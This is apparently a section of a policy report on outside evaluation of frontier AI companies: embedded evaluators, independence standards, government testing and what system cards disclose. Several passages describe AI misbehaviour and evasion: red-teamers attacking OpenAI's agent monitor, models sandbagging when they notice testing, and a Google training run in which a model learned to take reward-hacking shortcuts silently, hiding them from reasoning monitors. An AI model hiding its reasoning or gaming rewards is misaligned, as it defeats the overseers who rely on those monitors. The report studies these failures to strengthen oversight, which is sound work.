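Evaluators can also keep up with a changing company by staying inside it permanently. Amodei proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, which argues for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, summarises the essay's plan in three steps. Every frontier company would take in permanent outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards that limit the pace, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

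The first step supports the other two, because a promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the proposal in full. Embedded evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of both the training process and the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place inside banks to work alongside staff. The comparison is appealing because a supervisor in the building can see a decision being made and ask about it the same day, while a visiting auditor has to rely on whatever records were kept months earlier.

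Anthropic committed to this step immediately and on its own. Nolan reports that the evaluators were to have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic then brought in evaluators in stages.

On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership on embedded evaluation with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the tasks as testing and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and trying out their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years. Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic pays for the work directly, although it would prefer pooled or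 government funding, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic gives much the same reason for this access as Brundage and colleagues. It can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the material to evaluators and lets them report evidence and conclusions. It asks evaluators to understand how tests of frontier models can mislead and to hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR relies on donations, although it accepts free use of companies' models.

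METR's six-person team has company computers and a workspace, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). But because the team's access is matched to that of the risk assessors, METR will probably miss anything managers keep from those employees.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on what was missing. Anthropic used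 this right heavily. It can therefore remove most of the evidence for a conclusion, and readers then have to trust METR's judgement in just the way that worries Cotra.

This access goes beyond assurance level AAL-1 and in some respects beyond AAL-2, because the evaluators are there continuously and can talk to staff. But AAL-3 would also require authority to examine anything, white-box access to every model, several accredited auditors and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports. Anthropic promises none of these in full in its announcements. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

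### What the other companies have done

Two of Amodei's rivals approved of his essay the day it appeared, according to AP's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that his company would commit to one of the essay's proposals and would "have more to share soon". Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", which did not commit his company to anything.

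OpenAI does not appear to have announced a permanent embedded team since then. The closest thing is an exercise that METR published on 22 October, in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new weaknesses. The exercise gave outsiders access to a system the public never sees, and the system was well chosen given how OpenAI's monitoring had failed in July, but the access was temporary and the two examined only that system.

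In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the White House accord, which Google, Meta and Nvidia also signed, as advocating "similar steps across the industry". This description is generous because the accord does not specify what an auditor may see. A signatory could hire a firm for an AAL-1 audit of one product, or for something less, and still keep its promise.

### Access without authority

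If the METR team at Anthropic discovered that a new model was dangerous and that managers intended to release it anyway, the team could object and publish a redacted report, but it couldn't stop the release. Gyges thinks this makes the comparison with banking absurd. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't remove them and faces penalties if it defies them. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and METR's staff know this. Gyges's other complaints include METR's size (about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic) and its social ties to people at AI companies. But a larger evaluator with fewer ties would have the same lack of authority if it stayed only as long as the company wanted.

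The attack on Hugging Face suggests how much an evaluator's authority matters. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI might well have learned of the June alarm, asked why the hacking test was still running, and taken the question to the board. With the right to report incidents, she might even have gone public in the two weeks before the break-in. All of that could have helped, but the staff who let the test continue already knew what the agents were doing, and an evaluator without authority could only have tried to change their minds.

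Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing complements regulation but does not replace it, and that it needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply. They want private auditors to do most of the auditing because governments struggle to hire enough experts, and to avoid giving any one institution so much power over AI. Governments would set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent or misleading audits. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", using government-approved standards, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do. Pressure on companies would come from others, such as government buyers who insist on an audit and insurers who offer better terms to customers of audited models.

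This is a good answer to the objection that audits are useless without enforcement powers. Financial auditors can't close a company, but lenders read their reports. The answer is less convincing for Heron, because most of the official powers in the plan are powers over auditors. The new body could strike off a firm that had passed Heron carelessly, but it couldn't block Heron's release. Insurers and buyers can make a release less profitable, but usually only after it has happened, and they have no obvious influence over a model that the company uses only on its own systems.

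Amodei responds by asking for laws. He had already called in June 2026 for compulsory tests covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for government power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). His November essay makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace overall. It is therefore unfair to say that he wants the industry to govern itself indefinitely. But Karpf is right to ask in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) who should set the pace, since Amodei's own company is winning the race he wants to slow.

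Both replies rely on authority that does not yet exist. Gyges overstates the case by calling the arrangement a "fig leaf", because six people who can read internal documents and publish their conclusions will learn things no outsider could. But the comparison with bank supervisors fits the law Amodei is asking for much better than it fits Anthropic's current programme. METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation, and for now Anthropic can withdraw that invitation.

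## The case for evaluation outside the company's control

Many people who welcome METR's work inside Anthropic still think that no check a company arranges can replace scrutiny it does not control. They argue that this is true even if companies are honest, because whoever arranges a check chooses who carries it out, what they examine, when they start and what they may publish. A company that wants to release its model has a stake in all of those choices, and readers of the result can't see how different choices would have changed it.

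Tlaie and Farrell (2025) say in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside reviewers have fewer conflicts of interest, a wider range of methods and more credibility. A hired auditor can easily add new methods by bringing its own tests, but it will find it harder to avoid a conflict of interest because it presumably wants the company to hire it again.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said more bluntly in a talk that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, saying that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the company or by vendors it selects. "Entirely" is too strong, since the university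 group that attacks Heron after release needs nobody's permission, but the statement is close to true for models that are not yet public.

### Five conditions for embedded evaluators

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, a network of evaluation organisations published an open letter about them. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) appeared with more than 100 signatures, and Transluce's *Governance* page now gives the number as over 200. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models, founded and chairs the Forum. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, along with several people who run evaluation organisations and might do some of the work. They ask every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators on at least these terms:

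1. Independence. The company does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and offers no payment that depends on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
2. Several evaluators. The company takes in more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its employees.
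3. Transparency. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the board. The company may redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and has limited time to do it.
4. Protection from retaliation. The company does not punish evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions. They need protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue even after bad news.
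5. Access. Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces as senior employees who assess comparable risks, and can talk candidly with staff one to one. The company may withhold sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

These conditions are demanding. The first would rule out a firm that also sold the company a lot of consulting, and the fifth would rule out the two-week contract to check Heron's filters. But the fourth is hard to enforce, because the company still picks its evaluators and may pay them. If Heron's maker doesn't invite a critical evaluator back, it can always say it wanted different expertise.

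The third condition may also allow more secrecy than it seems to. Anthropic said it heavily redacted METR's October assessment to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A company could plausibly call such information intellectual property, which the letter accepts as a reason for secrecy.

The signatories describe embedding as a complement to wider outside oversight, including more public transparency and broader access for independent researchers. Their view is worth taking seriously partly because some of them would gain from saying that embedding is enough.

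### What the AEF-1 standard requires

The letter cites AEF-1 as one example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. The Forum published AEF-1 in December 2025. It sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations described as independent and comes with a checklist for evaluators to fill in.

Under Clause 2.2, the company whose system is under test must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator. If Heron's maker could dismiss the director of the nonprofit that tested Heron, the evaluation would not meet the standard.

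Clause 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, for example, Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control, bars staff from evaluations of any developer they work for or have a significant financial interest in, and discloses how much of its income comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025 it received no money from AI developers themselves, but 6% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees.

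Under clause 2.4, the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the particular evaluation, including any stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in the evaluator. The checklist also covers whether anyone on the team works for the tested company or a direct competitor at the same time.

That last question covers only the present. An engineer who left Heron's maker in March, started testing Heron for a nonprofit in April, and had an offer to return in June could truthfully answer no. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) reports that one of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic during the October assessment, and the checklist still recorded "No". Bak-Coleman learned this from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what the question required, but an evaluator with something to hide would not have volunteered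 the information. Scientific journals also ask about the past, and *PNAS*, for example, looks back 48 months. The Forum could close most of this gap by adding a line to the checklist.

Clause 2.2 covers control by the company under test, so it wouldn't stop a competitor such as OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that tests Anthropic. OpenAI has begun to take in embedded assessors too, and in November it announced that one would be Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that nothing public shows whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement.

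The Forum lists three evaluators, Transluce, METR and SecureBio, as early adopters. They can promise to disclose their own conflicts of interest, but they can't promise that a company will open its logs or invite them back. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 doesn't address the risk that an evaluator will go easy on a company to keep its future access.

A checklist also can't settle whether the public will trust these groups. In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces how money and staff move between AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve members. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into reducing risks from AI. He asks how readers would feel if oil companies funded a group called "Cleaner Futures". The comparison is a little unfair to people who left AI companies because they were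 worried about safety, but it explains why someone who distrusts the whole network would want evaluators from outside it.

### Researchers nobody invited

The simplest way to get such evaluators is to let anyone test the model. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues for making this easier, using software security as a model. Software companies routinely accept reports of security flaws from strangers and sometimes pay for them.

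They argue in part that more people find more flaws. Suppose Heron makes a certain dangerous mistake in one of every 10,000 conversations. A staff team that holds 2,000 test conversations has an 18% chance of seeing it at least once. If 100 outside researchers hold 200 conversations each, the chance that at least one of them sees it is 86%. Outsiders can add even more than this suggests, because they don't all try the same things. If the mistake appears only when someone asks about a child's medicine in Portuguese, and nobody on the staff tests in Portuguese, the staff won't find it however many conversations they hold.

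Finding a flaw is of limited use if the company never gets a report it can act on. A pharmacist in Lisbon who notices the mistake may not know whom to tell, or may send a complaint too vague for the company to reproduce the problem. Longpre and colleagues propose a standard form for flaw reports, rules of conduct for people who submit them, and a shared system for distributing them. The shared system matters because many products may run on Heron, and other companies' models may have the same flaw.

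Third, external researchers need legal protection. The pharmacist was using Heron normally, but a researcher who tries to get past the hacking filters may be breaking the company's terms of use, and could lose her account or face a lawsuit. A safe harbour is a commitment not to punish people for testing in good faith and within agreed rules. Without one, careful researchers are the most likely to give up, since criminals have already accepted the legal risk.

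A safe harbour could protect attackers who claim to be doing research, which is one reason to have rules of conduct. These rules might, for example, require researchers to report a working attack to the company before publishing it and to take no other users' data.

Chowdhury thinks outside evaluators can offer more depth, breadth and independence than companies' own testers. She is surely right that uninvited researchers can offer more breadth and independence. It is much more doubtful that they can offer more depth, because most of them have only black-box access, and only once the model is public. They are most useful for checking accuracy claims, since no audit that Heron's maker commissions will cover every hospital's patients.

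### Government testers

Governments can sometimes test a model before release, and they don't need the company's money. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), argues that outside testers in general can choose which risks to examine, free from conflicts of interest, and may find weaknesses that developers miss. It adds that repeated tests show officials how fast the technology is changing.

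It also argues that state bodies, unlike other external evaluators, can draw on national security information. A private auditor can check whether Heron explains a difficult step in making a pathogen. She probably doesn't know which step has stopped a particular terrorist group, but a government tester might.

The institute planned to test models in tiers. Quick automated tests would come first and give results in one to two weeks. If they showed a surprising jump in ability, staff would spend another week or two drawing out the model's full skill and looking for new attacks. The most worrying cases would get several weeks of expert attack, perhaps with trials of how much the model helps people. This is a sensible way to ration scarce experts, but a dangerous model that scores low on the quick tests would never reach the later ones. The institute acknowledged this and called it an open question.

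The institute also judged the science "too nascent" for evaluations to certify with confidence that a system is safe. One reason it gave was that it still had a long way to go before it could claim that its tests drew out close to the most a determined user could get from a model.

That judgement dates from before February 2025, when the institute took its present name, and AI has changed a great deal since. The institute does not appear to have published a newer view on certification. In July 2026, the international network of government institutes it belongs to completed its first guidance on best practice, NAAIMES (2026), which calls third-party evaluators "crucial" to trusted adoption of advanced AI. UK AISI (2026) endorses this view. The institute could hold it and still think that evaluators can't certify anything.

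In its account of the network's discussions, UK AISI lists as open questions what evaluators should test first, how much they should reveal about their methods, and how flexible a standard report should be. Participants also noted that evaluations do not always measure risk. A regulator would want most of these issues resolved before treating a test result as a certificate.

Government testers may also be subject to the company's control. The institute said it worked with companies on its early tests of unreleased models. Until government testers have a legal right to access models, they need companies' permission, as METR does, though a company may find it more awkward to refuse a government.

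### A standards body for the industry

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a way to make testing harder to refuse. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026, he suggested that the United States create a standards body for frontier AI, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members' fees fund it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

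In the AI version, a company whose model scored above certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks would count as a frontier lab. At first, it would voluntarily share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for skill at hacking, help with biological weapons, signs of deception and attempts to get around safeguards. It would initially consult the labs when designing the tests, but later it would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the method had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass before its maker could release it in the US market.

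In its final form, Hassabis's proposal would take away most of the choices a company makes when it commissions an audit. Heron's maker could not pick the tester, see the questions in advance or release the model if it failed. None of the other arrangements described so far is as strict, and Hassabis deserves credit for proposing this one for his own company.

It is less clear whether the body would be independent. Hassabis expects most of its money to come from industry. If each of the six signatories of the White House accord supplied a sixth of the budget, the body might hesitate to upset any of them. He also wants independent experts on the board, which would help. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* similarly proposes pooling company money to pay outside assessors. Pooling weakens the link between one company's payment and one evaluator's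 verdict, but all the companies may share an interest in easy tests.

The compulsory stage also assumes that passing the tests is meaningful evidence of safety, which is close to the certification that the UK institute thought premature. Hassabis's plan allows for this by delaying the requirement until the tests work. But someone has to decide when they do, and the companies would have an obvious reason to keep saying that they don't yet. The reviews are also tied to release, so the body would probably never have seen the OpenAI research model behind July's attack.

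Hassabis hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 and had discussed it with the White House, European officials and rival labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). In September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks about such a body, according to CNN reporting cited in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). That week Elon Musk suggested instead that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Rivals have the skill and the motive to look hard for flaws, but they also have reasons to exaggerate what they find and to copy what they see. A hospital would therefore have to discount a competitor's bad marks for Heron much as it discounts good marks from Heron's maker.

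### Does evaluation put the burden of proof in the wrong place?

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, signed the Forum's letter but told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" on their own. She wants measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find. The Center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) also warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

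Some critics go much further and think that evaluation is the wrong remedy altogether. They mostly worry that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and they want governments to forbid its development. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Experts disagree about whether advanced AI will cause human extinction, and nobody can currently rule it out.
2. If an activity might kill everyone, the people who want to carry it on should first have to prove that it won't.
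3. Under an evaluation regime, companies may carry on unless an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous.
4. Therefore, an evaluation regime puts the burden of proof on the public when it belongs on the companies.

The critics add that evaluators can't force a company to act on what they find, and that evaluation uses money and talent that could go into campaigning for a ban.

The argument is stronger than evaluators might like. The second premise is attractive, and many people already accept something like it for nuclear reactors. The UK institute's own caution also supports the critics. If no test can show that Heron is safe, a clean result shows only that certain testers didn't find a danger in the time they had, and a company will be tempted to present it as more than that.

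Evaluators can answer the third premise by pointing out that companies are allowed to carry on by default because few laws stop them, which would be just as true without any evaluators. Evaluation didn't shift the burden of proof away from companies, since the law had never placed it on them. And if a law did require Heron's maker to prove that Heron was safe, somebody competent would have to judge the proof. Drug regulation works this way in the United States, where the manufacturer has to make the case and government reviewers decide whether it succeeds. A country that wanted to apply the critics' second premise would therefore need good evaluators more than it does now.

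Evaluation can also place the burden of proof on the company. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them in public. If Heron's maker couldn't support its claim that Heron won't deceive its operators, that would count against the company, even if no outsider had proved that Heron schemes. Apollo Research concedes, however, that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

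This reply answers the objection about the burden of proof better than the one about wasted effort. Evaluators sometimes press for more than evaluation. The Forum's letter asks for enforced conditions, and Apollo Research's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has testified in the US Senate about misaligned AI. But nobody knows how many of the people now designing tests would otherwise have lobbied for a ban, or whether they would have been effective.

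## What published safety reports let outsiders check

A company that states its safety claims in public at least gives outsiders something to argue with. Whether they can verify those claims depends on what else it publishes. Suppose Heron's system card includes this sentence: "Heron scored 57% on our test of laboratory troubleshooting, below the 60% at which we would be concerned." A reader can believe that or not, but she can't check it. She would need at least eight more pieces of information:

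| What the reader needs | What might be wrong with the 57% |
|---|---|
| The task, with a sample question | The questions might cover textbook facts, when beginners usually fail at practical steps |
| The number of questions and runs | With only 20 questions, a single answer moves the score by five points |
| The elicitation | Heron might have refused many questions, and staff might have counted refusals as wrong answers |
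| The model version | Staff might have tested an earlier, weaker Heron |
| A human baseline | Experts might score only 40% |
| The scoring method | Another AI model might have marked the answers too strictly |
| The threshold, and when staff fixed it | Staff might have chosen 60% after seeing the result |
| Results left out | Heron might have scored 70% on a similar test |

Most of these items appear in STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of a model's skill with chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society, then set out 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. For full credit on the threshold criterion, for example, a company has to state which scores would show that the dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. Its criteria apply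 only to the tests that a company reports, so STREAM is less help with omitted results.

Sample size, thresholds and omitted results can together make a system card misleading even when every number in it is true. Suppose Heron would answer 65% of such questions correctly in the long run. On any one set of 100 questions, it has about a one in eight chance of scoring below 60%. If staff try five different sets and publish only the lowest score, the chance of a reassuring result rises to about one in two.

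Even a report that met every criterion might not let a reader repeat the test. As McCaslin and colleagues note, companies may use private questions, private software tools or unreleased versions of the model. Heron's biological tests, for instance, used a version without refusals. A complete report would let an expert find faults in the test's design, but she would still have to trust the company's claim that Heron scored 57%.

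### What recent reports contain

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers much of what it should. Of the items in the table, the task (under threat modelling), elicitation and the threshold have their own sections that apply to the chemical and biological tests. The assessment against Google's main threshold takes up about five pages, and the general section on elicitation about one. Other sections cover outside testing and whether the model noticed it was being tested and deliberately did badly. Sample sizes, model versions, human baselines, scoring and omitted results have no separate sections in the same chapter, so readers have to look for them within the assessments.

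Headings are weak evidence of what a report discloses, though, because a page on elicitation can list every prompt or just assure readers that the staff tried hard. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) looked for the details themselves in OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These older reports, all from spring 2025, were among the most detailed of their time.

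For most of the tests, two of the three researchers independently graded each STREAM criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then met to settle disagreements, and they sent their grades to the companies for comment before finalising them. All three had also helped to write STREAM, the standard they were applying.

At most 23 of the 28 criteria can apply to any one test, because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. OpenAI at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

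All three companies failed the same seven criteria. None gave a sample question, gave full details of elicitation, or said concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. The lack of detail on elicitation is probably the most serious omission, because elicitation can greatly change a score. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skill, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow the model several attempts.

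The human baseline matters nearly as much. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. This showed that the model had improved, but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of those comparisons is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the test.

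The o3 report shows how much the version of a test can matter. OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a virology test in which each question had one correct answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed this advice because it was published after the report, but a reader of the report would have thought the two models were equally good at virology.

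Some of these omissions are hard to justify as necessary secrecy. On the same virology test, Google DeepMind published margins of error but not the human baseline, and the other two companies did the reverse. If a competitor has already published a detail without harm, it was presumably safe to publish.

Reed and colleagues have the overall impression that reports have become more detailed over time, though they looked at only three reports, one type of risk and one type of test. The length of Google's Argon report fits that impression. But a company could meet every STREAM criterion with a bad test, because the standard covers only how tests are reported.

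### From a score to a conclusion

A reader who has every score may still not know why the company thinks its model is safe. OpenAI's o3 report gave results from four biology tests. The model matched or beat human experts on three and did well on the fourth, which OpenAI thought was becoming too easy to be informative. OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet give beginners meaningful help with known biological threats, but were close to doing so.

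That conclusion may well have been right, because answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than doing it. But OpenAI didn't explain how it got from those scores to "not yet", or what score would have changed its answer. Critics argue that results like these look at least as much like evidence of danger as of safety, so the company's conclusion depends mostly on reasoning it didn't state.

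Reed and colleagues suggest that companies publish in advance which results would indicate a substantially higher risk. Companies could still revise their interpretation afterwards, as long as they explained why. This seems a modest request because Anthropic's Claude 4 report already gave thresholds for individual tests, though it didn't state how they would combine into a verdict.

*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) finds a related problem in OpenAI's system card for an older model, GPT-4o. OpenAI rated the model's persuasiveness as "Medium" risk. Under thresholds OpenAI had set beforehand, the model's voice was low risk and its text "marginally" crossed into medium. OpenAI disclosed all of this, but "Medium" is easier to repeat than the results behind it, and people who see only the label will miss how close the decision was.

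A good report also separates the model's behavior from the effect of its safeguards. Samadi points to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gives success rates for one type of attack with and without safeguards. Without a figure for Heron with its filters off, the 990 blocked attempts out of 1,000 are weak evidence that the filters work.

### Who did the testing, and on what terms

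STREAM covers the test, but readers also need to know about the testers. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every evaluation report should cover six subjects:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, and what change to the model would make the findings out of date
- how they did it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
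- how they were chosen and paid, which the proposal calls integrity
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected

For each, the auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. An audit card can be a separate document or part of a system card.

Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, some by companies and some by outside evaluators. A report got 2 points for covering a subject thoroughly, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated and 1.15 for how they evaluated it, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity. Seventeen reports contained nothing on how the evaluators were chosen or paid.

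Outside evaluators did no better on this than companies. All seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute scored zero for integrity. The evaluators may have had nothing embarrassing to disclose, but readers couldn't tell from the reports. AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest, which METR has since adopted, should help.

### How much companies disclose overall

The Foundation Model Transparency Index takes a much wider view than STREAM. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other people can build products on, and the index scores its developer out of 100 for openness about everything from training data to energy use. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition, found that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 41. The 13 companies fell into three groups:

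| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Of the six companies that signed the White House accord, four are in the middle group and xAI is in the bottom group. The index doesn't cover the sixth, Nvidia.

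The average fell partly because the index changed. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and added some companies for the first time. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not, even though it is one of the most open companies.

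A high transparency score isn't evidence of safety, because IBM could publish everything about a dangerous model and still get 95. The more useful finding is that companies usually disclose that they tested for risks but give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the tests. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model may have memorised the answers. Memorisation inflates test scores, which is mainly a problem for claims about accuracy.

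Some products have no public system card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reviews public documents for 14 popular image and video generators. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. Those companies may still have good safeguards, but outsiders have no card in which to look for them. Among the generators with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections specifically on child safety and child sexual abuse material.

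Developers who build on a model whose weights anyone can download need different details. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers a template for a "safety card" that covers known failures, gaps in testing and where the model's safety training came from. For instance, if another AI model supplied feedback during that training, the model's developer should state how much of the feedback humans verified.

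### A mistake that only Google could report

Disclosure can also reveal things outsiders had no way of discovering. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake in one of Google's training runs. During training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high mark without doing the task properly. Developers can often catch this by reading the reasoning the model writes before it answers. In this run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

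Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's full report. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the model by looking for such words would have wrongly thought it was improving. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty had taught it not to mention them.

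For every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, about 11 were silent. If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model would have taken 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled while the obvious warning sign became less common.

No outsider could have found this. The run was small and formed no part of any model Google released, so the public could not test it, and an auditor hired to examine Argon would have had little reason to look at it. The finding is also useful to outside evaluators, because they too read models' reasoning. They now have better grounds for asking whether a developer penalised that reasoning in training before they are reassured by a transcript that shows no problems.

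Readers can't verify the figures, but they have good reason to believe them because companies rarely invent their own mistakes. This mistake was also fairly easy to admit, since no product was involved and Google uses the episode to support its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. Outsiders can't tell how many other, more embarrassing mistakes Google or its competitors have kept private.

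### Omission and justified secrecy

An auditor could find some of what a company leaves out. If Heron's staff had made 1,200 attempts to get past the filters and reported only 1,000, an auditor with the logs could ask what happened to the other 200.

Better forms and automatic checks won't show an outside reader what a report leaves out. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for bringing published test results together, acknowledges that an accurate but incomplete entry can pass validation even when it omits something more important. Amodei has admitted that Anthropic chooses what goes into its own reports, and that remains true even when every field is filled in.

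Even an auditor can find only what somebody recorded. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, but nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test for that ability did not yet exist. Even with complete honesty, Google could not have reported the result in the system card.

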